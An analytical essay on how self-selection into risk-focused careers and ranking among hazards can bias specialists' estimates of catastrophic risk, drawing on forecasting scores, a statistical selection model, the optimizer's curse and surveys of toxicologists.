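# Self-selection into risk-focused careers and the accuracy of specialists' risk estimates

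## The question and the concepts it needs

In the study of risk, self-selection means that people join a group for reasons connected to a belief that someone later measures in that group. A person who thinks nuclear war is likely has more reason to spend a career preventing it than a person who thinks it is unlikely. When a government or newspaper asks specialists (people whose job is to study or reduce a hazard) how likely the hazard is, their average answer therefore depends on who took the job as well as on the hazard itself. This hardly matters for car crashes, because anyone can count them. But nuclear war, engineered epidemics and advanced AI have no long record to count, so specialists' opinions make up much of the available evidence.

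In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, raised this problem with two examples. Staff of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave high odds that AI would destroy the world. A website on nuclear risk gave very high odds of nuclear war, which by its figures was the most likely way for an American under 40 to die in the following year. Each group had someone with a fair claim to know its subject best, Eliezer Yudkowsky for AI and Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known for his work in cryptography, for nuclear war. But the contributor wrote that Yudkowsky worked on AI because he thought it was the greater danger, and that Hellman worked on nuclear war because he rated that threat higher than most people did. The contributor asked whether there was a sensible way to correct for this self-selection.

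Both hazards could be serious, so the two estimates are compatible. But the same self-selection into jobs would produce two alarmed groups even if one hazard were minor.

### Scoring a forecast

To correct an estimate, one needs a notion of what it means for an estimate to be off. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen about one time in five. The usual measure of accuracy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. For $n$ occasions and $r$ possible outcomes it is

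$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasting scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. (Many later writers count only one of the two outcomes in a yes-or-no question, which halves every figure.) Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry.

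In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored a worse 0.42, because a constant forecast does not separate wet days from dry ones. A further set of 85 forecasts had the opposite fault. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters gave a chance below 20%, 40% of the time when they said 60 to 79%, and only half the time when they said 80% or more. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but most of their probabilities were too high. A risk specialist may likewise know better than any outsider which routes to disaster are more dangerous, yet overstate the danger of all of them.

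The score is nearly useless for a single catastrophe. If the event does not occur, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.02, and both look excellent. Waiting longer adds little evidence. Hellman has put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, within a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. The fifteen years since 2011 without such a war had a probability of about 96% at the bottom of that range and about 63% at the top, a ratio of only about 1.5.

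Small probabilities are also awkward to compare in percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the expected harm by ten, while going from 10% to 50% multiplies it by only five, even though the second step is far larger in percentage points. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put such steps on one scale. On it, 0.1% becomes −6.9, 1% becomes −4.6, 10% becomes −2.2 and 50% becomes 0. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes addition. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. If two people start at 1% and 10% and both meet evidence with a ratio of five, they end at about 5% and 36%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are as far apart in log-odds as when they began, so sharing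 evidence need not remove a difference that people brought into a field.

One reply in the 2011 thread proposed this kind of calculation. Its writer advised people who could judge the arguments directly to do so, and everyone else to compare how probable the visible facts would be if AI risk were low and if it were high. The writer thought that even in a low-risk world, somebody would probably be making a living by raising false alarms about AI. An alarmed expert is therefore about as likely to exist either way, so the ratio is close to one, its logarithm is close to zero, and belief should barely move. The writer gave more weight to a less common fact, that this alarmist had also founded a community devoted to better reasoning. That fact is evidence against fraud, but much weaker evidence against self-selection, which fills a field with sincere people.

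The same reply also contained a direct argument that AI is safe only if humans cannot create a superintelligence or if any superintelligence would arrive at a human-friendly morality by itself, and that nobody could be confident of either. The argument omits the possibility that the builders deliberately make the system safe. This objection concerns the argument's content, so it holds regardless of what drew its author to the subject.

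### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose specialists give some hazard a 10% probability, and forecasters who work outside the field give it 1%. The specialists may have held their view before they entered the field, learned it from the evidence, or absorbed it from colleagues. They may also hold it, or at least state it, because their income depends on it. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, but they have different observable effects.

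If prior belief causes the gap, the gap would exist when specialists start work. Students who later join the field would already differ from their classmates, and years on the job would add little to the difference. People randomly assigned to study the same material would end up with much lower risk estimates than the volunteers.

If evidence is the cause, those conscripts would end up with estimates close to the specialists', whatever they had thought at the start. Specialists should also do better on seed questions, which have known or soon-known answers and test a forecaster's calibration. Their learning should be specific to their subject, since a career in AI safety teaches little about nuclear weapons. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a hint against this last prediction. In a large forecasting tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended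 to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. A general disposition to worry would produce that pattern, but so might a considered view that governments handle every kind of danger badly.

Colleagues influence one another's estimates through deference, which means adopting an estimate because others hold it. It is useful to compare people's public estimates with their independent impressions, the estimates they would give if they set aside others' opinions. Where deference is strong, independent impressions should vary more than public estimates, estimates should cluster by office or research group, and newcomers' estimates should move towards the local average in months when no new evidence has appeared.

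Finally, if income influences risk estimates, there should be an affiliation effect, meaning that specialists with the same training but different kinds of employer give different answers. This effect alone would not show that income is the cause, because people also choose their employers, and a toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are harmless may prefer to work for a manufacturer. Better evidence would come from people who change jobs or retire, or from comparing confidential answers with signed ones. Without specific evidence, the income explanation can be used to dismiss any estimate, high or low, since a safety researcher's job may depend on the danger being large and an AI company's profits may depend on it looking small. Applying it to a particular estimate therefore requires evidence about the people and money involved.

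Selection can also continue long after entry, which makes these tests harder to interpret. The economist Philip Trammell describes how this happens in an essay quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find the arguments weak leave, and those who find them strong stay for the next round. After several rounds, most people who know the later arguments believe the claim, whether or not it is true, because only those persuaded by the earlier arguments stayed to hear them.

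To see how strong the filter can be, suppose an argument has ten steps, and each step convinces 90% of the people who hear it, independently of the others. If people leave at the first step they reject, 90% of those who reach the last step accept the conclusion. If everyone heard all ten steps, only 35% would accept the whole argument. Believers would also notice, correctly, that 90% of people accept whichever step a given sceptic rejects. In a survey, belief would rise with years of study, which would look like learning even though nobody had changed their mind. Only a study that follows the same people, including those who leave, can distinguish learning from filtering.

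Raemon, a commenter on the essay, objected that the quality of the critics' replies is also evidence. Raemon had become convinced of AI risk over four years, partly by reading its opponents and finding that they missed the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence, but thought they could only be weak evidence because the filter was so strong and so hard to remove. Raemon's test is at least based on what the critics wrote, rather than only on how many of them stayed.

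### How the two founders came to their views

The person who recommended Bayes' rule in the 2011 reply also disputed the puzzle's history. According to the reply, Yudkowsky went into AI to bring about the Singularity (the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to remake the world) as soon as possible, and decided only later that AI was dangerous. By this account, he would still have been in AI even if he had thought nuclear war was the worse threat, because he would have seen a superintelligence as the best protection against it.

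In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that they would have been lethal. He had noticed the safety problem by 2001 but did not slow down, partly, he thought, because a researcher who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost standing. He wrote this six years later, when his reputation rested on his later view, but his account is supported by the fact that he founded the institute in 2000 to speed up AI. Neither prior belief nor income explains his change of mind well.

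Hellman took a different path. He told Columbia University's K1 Project (2016) that his wife had "kind of dragged me along" to a group founded by a retired Stanford professor, and that it took him about six months to see the value in it. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on his work, the group existed to persuade people that nuclear weapons threatened global destruction. In 1982 Hellman took eighteen months of unpaid leave to volunteer for it, during which he became convinced that such destruction would come unless people changed how they thought about war. He began to calculate the odds about fifteen years later. So he did not join for the reason given in the puzzle, but his belief did come before his estimate, as the puzzle describes. We cannot tell from his account whether he was persuaded by evidence or by the company of people whose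 purpose was to persuade.

These histories weaken the puzzle less than they seem to, because enthusiasts who go into AI and stay optimistic become AI developers, and only those who convert are later counted among the risk specialists. To learn anything from the conversions, we would need to know how many people examined the same question equally hard and did not convert. Recruits who joined after the founders had made their views public are a different case, since they knew what kind of organisation they were joining.

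### Selection on both sides

People who build a technology have usually chosen that work, just as risk specialists have chosen theirs, and those who thought the technology dangerous or hopeless had reason to go elsewhere. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI research, and more likely still to enter the part of it that aims at general intelligence. Researchers in that part expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, but the group allows that expertise could explain the difference as easily as selection could. It also proposes a useful standard of comparison, the estimate that randomly chosen people would give if they became well informed, which neither developers nor risk specialists can supply because they chose their fields.

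Self-selection also distorts the average estimate among outsiders, because the worried ones leave to join the field. Suppose that among a hundred outside forecasters, ten put a hazard at 20% and ninety put it at 1%. Their average is 2.9%. If the ten take jobs in the field, the outside average drops to 1%, though no one has changed their mind. AI Impacts expects most of the distortion to be in the selected group, because the group left behind is usually far larger. That is reasonable when comparing AI researchers with the general public, but less safe for superforecasters, outside forecasters chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions, who are few enough for a handful of departures to matter.

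Sorting people into groups biases a collection of predictions when some groups supply more of them than others; as AI Impacts also points out, the sorting alone does not. In one collection of public statements since 2000 about when human-level AI will arrive, 29 out of 41 came from AI researchers of some kind. The imbalance grows when some people have no reason to state their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have reason to mention it, so a reader who collects the predictions finds only early ones. Risk estimates probably have the same bias, since a person who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely seldom calculates how unlikely. Hellman told the K1 Project that he had spent six years trying,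 without success, to get Congress to authorise a National Academies study of nuclear risk. Without that study, his own preliminary figures were among the few available to cite.

Self-selection makes agreement among specialists weaker evidence than it looks, so it is a reason to rely less on that agreement and more on the arguments. It doesn't show that a specialist's estimate is wrong, or justify assuming that the hazard is small. The people who join may even be nearest the truth. If the real chance of some disaster is 10%, most people guess 1%, and only those who guess above 5% take up the work, then the field is heavily selected but still closer to right than everyone else.

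How much selection can bias an estimate depends on how the estimate was made. AI Impacts notes that the worry applies to personal judgments and not to explicit procedures that others can check. Hellman's calculation combines the two. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* reports that he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba and multiplied three numbers: a 6% chance each year of an event that could start such a crisis, a 33% chance that the event grows into a major crisis, and a 10 to 50% chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. The product ranges from about 0.2% to 1% a year. The first two numbers come from named episodes, including the American missiles in Turkey and a threatened blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and historians can dispute whether each should count. The third rests on Hellman's reading of the 1962 crisis and of what the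 participants said about it, not on a frequency, and it accounts for the whole fivefold range in the result. An inclination to alarm could affect this number most. A critic who thinks 50% is too high can still argue from the record of 1962, without knowing how Hellman came to the subject.

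## How selection moves a group's average estimate

Self-selection distorts a group's average estimate more when beliefs differ widely, when few people enter the field and when entry closely follows belief. A textbook result about the normal distribution connects these quantities and implies that even a weak link between belief and entry can matter.

### The basic model

Suppose that, among everyone who could plausibly have gone to work on some hazard, beliefs about it, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution. The mean, $m$, is the best estimate that the available evidence supports, and the standard deviation, $s$, measures how much people differ. Each person's inclination to join the field depends partly on belief and partly on other factors, such as talent, salary and chance meetings. Inclination is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its correlation with belief is $r$.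 People join if their inclination exceeds a cut-off $z$, and $q$ is the fraction who do.

Among those who join, the average inclination is

$$\frac{1}{q}\int_z^{\infty} t\,\varphi(t)\,dt=\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Someone whose inclination is one unit above average holds a belief that is, on average, $r\cdot s$ above $m$. The entrants' mean belief is therefore

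$$m+r\,s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

which contains the same ratio that the economist James Heckman used to correct for selected samples.

Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5% (−2.94 in log-odds) and $s$ is 1.5, so that about two-thirds of people give estimates between 1% and 19%. One person in forty joins the field, so $q$ is 2.5%, $z$ is 1.96 and $\varphi(z)/q$ is 2.34. If belief alone decides who joins ($r=1$), the entrants' mean log-odds are −2.94 + 1.5 × 2.34 = 0.56, which corresponds to a risk of 64%. Nobody in the field would put the risk below about 50%.

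No real career choice depends on belief alone. At $r=0.3$, belief accounts for only 9% of the variation in people's inclination to join ($r^2$), and an interviewer would struggle to notice its effect in any one recruit. Yet the entrants' mean log-odds is still −1.89, equivalent to a probability of 13%, so selection has multiplied the group's odds by 2.9. If later learning removes half of this error, the average falls to about 8%.

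Learning may remove less than half of the gap that selection creates between specialists' average estimate and other people's. When two groups see the same evidence and interpret it the same way, their estimates stay equally far apart in log-odds. Study therefore narrows the gap only to the extent that newcomers had misread, or never seen, evidence that they later read correctly.

| Correlation of entry with belief ($r$) | Entrants' average | After learning removes half the error | Spread among entrants (1.5 in the whole population) |
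|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 6% | 1.49 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 8% | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 13% | 1.24 |
| 1.0 | 64% | 23% | 0.51 |

Shrinking a field a hundredfold raises its average estimate less than doubling $r$ does. With $r$ at 0.3, a field that takes one person in ten averages about 10%, and a field that takes one in a thousand averages about 19%.

Selection also narrows the spread of opinion. The standard deviation among entrants is $s\sqrt{1-r^2\lambda(\lambda-z)}$, where $\lambda=\varphi(z)/q$. When belief alone decides entry, this is about a third of the original spread, and half of the field's members give estimates between 50% and 60%. An outsider would probably take such close agreement as a sign of strong evidence, even though it came entirely from the entry rule. At $r=0.3$, the spread shrinks by only 4%, so members still disagree with one another almost as much as the public does,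 although selection has nearly tripled the odds implied by their average estimate. Wide disagreement within a field is therefore poor evidence that selection has not shifted its average.

These averages are means of log-odds, converted back to probabilities, and they lie close to the median answer. The ordinary mean of the same people's probabilities is higher because a few large answers dominate it. In this example, it is about 10% for the whole population and about 20% for the entrants at $r=0.3$. Comparing the mean of one survey with the median of another can produce a twofold gap even without self-selection.

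### What the model leaves out

People join a field for many reasons besides their estimate of the risk. Some care unusually strongly about future generations and would take the job even if they put the risk at 1%. Others have a rare skill, or choose a problem because hardly anyone else is working on it. These motives lower $r$ when they are unrelated to beliefs about the risk. The link between belief and entry may also weaken or reverse among the most alarmed, since a person who puts catastrophe at 99% may regard prevention as hopeless and do something else. If the talents that get people hired also make them better judges of evidence, the entrants' average estimate will be closer to $m$ than the formula predicts.

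More seriously, the formula ignores differences in knowledge. It places the best estimate at the centre of everyone's beliefs, including those of people who have never thought about the subject, and so treats the entrants' entire difference from that centre as error. But a microbiologist who has seen laboratory accidents may be both more worried and better informed than average. If knowledge and concern go together, $m$ is too low, and part of the apparent selection bias is the field's greater accuracy. A single survey cannot separate bias from accuracy, since the same people are more worried and better informed in either case.

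The model also covers only who enters the field, but who leaves later can move the average in either direction. Suppose half of the entrants at $r=0.3$ later leave, and staying also correlates with belief at 0.3. The average among those who remain rises from 13% to about 18%, even though nobody has seen new evidence or changed their mind. If instead the most worried people burn out first, with a correlation of the same strength, the average falls to about 10%.

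### Selection among hazards

Before a field can recruit anyone, someone has to choose its hazard from many candidates, usually because an early estimate of its risk was among the highest. Choosing this way means that the early estimates for the chosen hazards are too high on average, even when nobody is biased towards alarm.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) demonstrated the effect for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended option tends to be worth less than estimated, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is favourable. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook illustration in which every option has a true value of zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The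 highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of thirty averages about 2.

The exaggeration shrinks as the true values get further apart, though more slowly than first reported. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler revised the results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally published. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so a correct choice often comes with an exaggerated estimate. At a gap of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

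The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that an optimizer can decide well but will still be too optimistic about the value of the chosen option. A reader of Gelman's post compared this with bidding for a building contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs, and Gelman agreed that this "winner's curse" has a similar structure. Having plenty of data does not remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the problem in software that matches refugees to places, where analysts use one statistical model to infer how well a policy would have done and get overly optimistic answers.

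When some estimates are noisier than others, the optimizer's curse can also change which option ranks first. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. Nine others have labels that may be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of these is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 5 fewer coins than someone who picks the accurately labeled one. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites work by Denrell and Liu (2012) on this kind of reversal, which requires the reliability of the estimates to vary enough between options. The commenter suspects that it does vary enough between options such as AI safety research and giving cash to poor households.

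The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to pull hardest on the noisiest. If true values have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\mu$ and errors one of $\sigma_V$, and both follow bell curves, the share of an estimate's distance from the prior average that should survive is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_V/\sigma_\mu)^2}$$

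The blogger titotal tried this on imaginary charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). The charities' true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for well-studied charities, so $\alpha$ is 0.8, and 200 for speculative ones, so $\alpha$ is 0.2. A speculative charity therefore needs an estimate four times as large to rank equally after the correction. Without the correction, a speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

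### A simulation of ranked threats

In June 2026 titotal applied the idea to human extinction, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* In the simulation, a researcher examines 100 threats and ranks them. The true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at one in ten million, so threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error. The error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation caps estimates at 100%.

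In one run, the researcher estimated the top threat's probability at 6.64% when it was actually 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold.

Most of this number comes from the size of the assumed errors. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the largest error is therefore a factor of around 100,000. The top-ranked threat does not always have the largest error, but its error is typically close to the largest, because the true probabilities differ far less than the errors do. The same reasoning explains titotal's other results. The median overestimate is a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats and about a million with a thousand. Each order of magnitude taken off the standard deviation of the errors cuts the median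 overestimate roughly a hundredfold.

The commenter dan.pandori objected that the true threats in the simulation span only about two orders of magnitude while the errors span eight, and concluded that the parameters "fully" explain the result. In reply, titotal reran the simulation with smaller errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude and a power law with an exponent of 1.5, which makes very dangerous threats less rare. The median overestimate fell from about 60,000-fold to over 100-fold. That is still large, but changing two uncertain inputs by half a unit each removed more than 99% of the effect, so the 50,000 in the title carries very little information.

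The choice of prior matters even more for expected harm. In titotal's default world, the chance that even one of 100 threats truly has a probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand, so a researcher who reports such a threat is almost certainly mistaken. Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives a threat estimated at 1% a median true probability of about one in three million. Its average true probability is much higher, around one in 85,000, because the few such estimates that are close to right account for most of it. The average is the right figure to multiply by the size of the loss, so the 1% estimate should be divided by about 850, rather than by the roughly 29,000 that the median implies.

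If the errors stay the same but true threats vary as widely as the errors do, in a bell curve centred on one in a million, about two threats in every hundred would really exceed 1%. A threat estimated at 1% would have a median true probability of 0.01% but an average of about 0.7%, so a reader interested in expected harm would hardly need to discount the estimate. There is no record of human extinctions to show which of these distributions is right. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one, but conceded that those examples compare small and large events of one kind, whereas the simulation compares different kinds of threat.

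The simulated errors are also independent. Real errors would be correlated, since a researcher who is too pessimistic about governments will overrate both nuclear war and engineered epidemics. An error shared by all the threats moves the whole list up or down without changing the ranking. If three-quarters of the variance in the errors were shared, the unshared part would have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead of two, and by titotal's rule of thumb the overestimate would drop from 60,000 to about 600. titotal left out shared errors and expected that including them would weaken the curse.

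Finally, the imaginary researcher never revises a raw estimate. An estimator who had already combined the evidence with a sensible prior would have no curse to correct. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes such an adjustment by multiplying its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the case for them relies heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for similar adjustments in published estimates of extinction risk and found none, but allowed that some people may quietly lower a first guess of 20% to 5% out of modesty. Jim Buhler, another commenter, asked where the right prior would come from. A new health programme can be compared with hundreds of others, but it is much less clear what to compare with a first-of-its-kind threat to humanity, and the amount of shrinkage depends on the prior chosen.

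A commenter named Jack_S made a different complaint, that the simulation doesn't model learning. Several people independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it, and evidence about what AI systems can do has accumulated since. This is a good reason to doubt that an early ranking error alone could explain today's concern. titotal had anticipated part of this objection. Independent random errors would put a different threat at the top each time, yet AI, nuclear war and engineered disease keep ranking highest. titotal attributed this to a close-knit community whose later estimates borrowed from earlier ones. That explanation could be right, but it depends on the history of who influenced whom, and the simulation provides no evidence for it.

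These objections don't change the direction of the effect. If a hazard became famous because someone's rough estimate of its risk was high, that estimate was probably too high, unless the person who made it had already allowed for this selection. As titotal points out, the same problem affects people who never ranked hazards themselves, because journalists ask them about AI rather than supervolcanoes only after others have done the ranking. The size of the correction depends on how widely true risks vary compared with the errors in the estimates, and no one has measured either.

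### Worry about hazards that are hard to analyse

In another of titotal's simulations, half of the threats were estimated with errors of one order of magnitude and half with errors of two. The top threat from the less certain half looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the other half, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, so titotal suggested that someone who shared Ord's estimates but thought the AI one much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the bigger danger.

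Ben Garfinkel, in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, starts from the same pattern but reaches nearly the opposite advice. He notes that Ord's list ranks hazards roughly by how hard they are to study, and his explanation doesn't require anyone to have made an error. Suppose that on first hearing about each of several dangers, a sensible person gives a 10% chance that it is a major threat to human survival. Further study should then be reassuring about nine times in ten. Researchers make quick progress on climate change, where they have tested models, records of past temperatures and precise concepts, but slow progress on misaligned AI, where they have had to rely on abstract arguments and loose analogies. After some years the person will probably have stopped worrying about the hazards that are easier to study and will still be at 10% on the harder ones.

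Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each has a 90% chance of never paying out and a 10% chance of always paying out, and the player cannot see the winnings. The first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays out. The second has no markings. A rational player ends up preferring the second machine, even while knowing that a similar call about it, if possible, would probably be disappointing. By analogy, it can be right to worry most about misaligned AI even though better-informed people in the future will probably think the worry was excessive.

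Whether the reader should discount an opaque risk therefore depends on how the estimate was made. Garfinkel's 10% already includes the prior, so one in ten opaque hazards with that number would be real and the estimate needs no correction. titotal's researcher reports an estimate that leaves out the prior, so it needs to be lowered before anyone acts on it. Either kind of estimate would produce the list in Ord's book, so the list doesn't show which kind it contains.

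The result depends heavily on the 10% starting figure. One commenter on Garfinkel's post thought that about 99% of the ideas that prompt the reaction "maybe that could be huge" would turn out to be harmless on inspection. Even if each of those kept a 1% risk and the remaining idea in a hundred were certain doom, the starting figure could not exceed 0.99 × 1% + 1% × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that most of these ideas, like honeybee collapse, do deserve less than 1%, and that the 10% was meant for the few most plausible cases, such as overpopulation as it looked in the 1960s. Another commenter argued that a technology more powerful than humans might justify starting at 50%. Garfinkel had already remarked that people seem to start from very different estimates, and that later evidence cannot bring them together when the hazard is opaque. Garfinkel also acknowledges that the argument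 has little force for people who think the existing case for AI risk is close to decisive, because for them the hazard is not opaque.

Selection among people also has its largest effect on opaque hazards, because people's beliefs about them vary most and the shift in the basic model is proportional to $s$, the spread of beliefs in the population. With the earlier figures and $r$ at 0.3, an estimate of 5% in the population becomes 7% among entrants if people broadly agree about the hazard ($s$ of 0.5) and 30% if they disagree widely ($s$ of 3). A field that studies something nobody can measure may therefore have a high average estimate because the hazard ranked first on a noisy list, because research has not yet been able to reassure anyone, and because its members came from the high end of a very wide range of opinion.

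### Weighing arguments or the people who make them

All of these corrections treat an estimate as a reading from an instrument of unknown quality. Someone who can follow the reasoning behind the estimate can check it instead. Once the reader knows everything relevant about the argument, the author's motives add no information. Every widely held view has passed through some social filter, so the existence of a filter alone is no reason to stay undecided. On a question that people have disputed publicly for decades, the main effect of the filter may be that readers need extra hours to find the best arguments on the less popular side.

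This reply is right about a reader who judges arguments perfectly, but real readers make mistakes, and a self-selected field affects which arguments reach them. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to arguments as well as to threats. Suppose a field produces ten independent arguments for its conclusion, all sound if the conclusion is true and all unsound if it is false, and a reader finds sound arguments convincing 80% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. If the reader hears one argument picked at random and is convinced, the odds that the conclusion is true should be multiplied by four. But if the reader hears only the argument they would find most convincing, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being convinced when the conclusion is false and an almost 100% chance when it is true. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, even though the reader has examined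 the argument just as carefully.

Readers can avoid this problem by also seeing the arguments that failed. A reader who hears all ten arguments and finds eight convincing has very strong evidence for the conclusion, while finding only two convincing is equally strong evidence against it. The reader doesn't need to know anything about the people who wrote the arguments.

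## Surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things, are much less alarmed about chemical risks than the public is. If worry were the main reason people chose to study a hazard, specialists would usually be more alarmed than the public. Toxicologists also disagree among themselves, and their answers vary with employer, gender and political outlook.

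### Toxicologists and the public

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, gave the same questionnaire to members of the US Society of Toxicology and to members of the public. The largest difference concerned dose. Toxicologists are trained to think that almost anything is poisonous in a large enough amount and harmless in a small enough one, whereas many members of the public classed chemicals as either safe or dangerous. A shorter account of the survey by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, reports a sample of 170 toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Fewer than half of the Portland sample, and fewer than a quarter of a later national one, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Four in ten said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals.

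Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues extended the work to Canada in *Intuitive Toxicology II*. In March 1993 they mailed a survey to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, and 150 replied. A polling firm had interviewed 1,506 members of the Canadian public by telephone the year before. Both groups rated 38 hazards on a four-point scale from almost no health risk to high risk, and the public was more likely to choose "high" for 36 of them. Ninety per cent of the toxicologists rejected the statement that most chemicals cause cancer, and two-thirds thought people worried too much about getting cancer from chemicals. The toxicologists rated smoking and car accidents highest.

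Knowledge explains part of this gap. People who know that not every exposure to a carcinogen is likely to cause cancer have less reason to fear traces of pesticide on food. But the public gave higher ratings to almost every item on a list that included tap water and crime, and toxicologists don't study crime as part of their training. Of the toxicologists who replied, 77% were men and 71% had doctorates or medical degrees, so they also differed from the public in sex and education. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) found that white men in the United States saw risks as much smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. Comparing a mostly male profession with the whole public therefore exaggerates how much toxicological knowledge reduces worry.

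Self-selection may also lower toxicologists' risk estimates, as it may for people who build a technology. Much of toxicologists' work is finding the dose at which a useful product is safe, and many of their employers make those products.

Toxicologists held much the same views two decades after the first survey. STATS's *Toxicologists’ Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) reports 937 complete replies from members of the US society. Only 9% saw a high risk in current exposure to bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that makers of baby bottles had just abandoned, while 89% rated smoking a high risk. Of those who rated Greenpeace, 96% said it overstated chemical risks, and 57% of those who rated the chemical industry's trade association said it understated them. STATS, a group at George Mason University that checks the use of statistics, introduced the results with a list of what it considered media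 scares, so it was hardly neutral. Even so, slight majorities of its respondents saw significant health risks in pesticides and in chemicals that disrupt hormones.

### The affiliation effect

Specialists' answers differed by employer most clearly on a question about animal tests. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people to suspected carcinogens, so regulators often rely on tumours in rats and mice. The surveys asked whether "we can be reasonably sure" that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study produces evidence that it does so in animals. They also asked more generally whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a 1994 survey that put both questions to 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312 replies.

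| Percentage who agreed | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer question | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada, cancer question | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Britain, cancer question | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Canada, general question | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| Britain, general question | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

Industry toxicologists were the least willing to infer human cancer from animal cancer in all three countries. The 27-point gap between industry and academia in the United States is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The gaps of 16 points in Canada and 10 in Britain could each be due to chance, because the groups were small (between 37 and 60 people in Canada). If the American respondents were split evenly among the three kinds of employer, the three surveys together give a gap of about 16 points, with a margin of error of about 9. That margin covers only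 sampling error. About two-thirds of the Canadian and British members did not reply, and they may have held different views.

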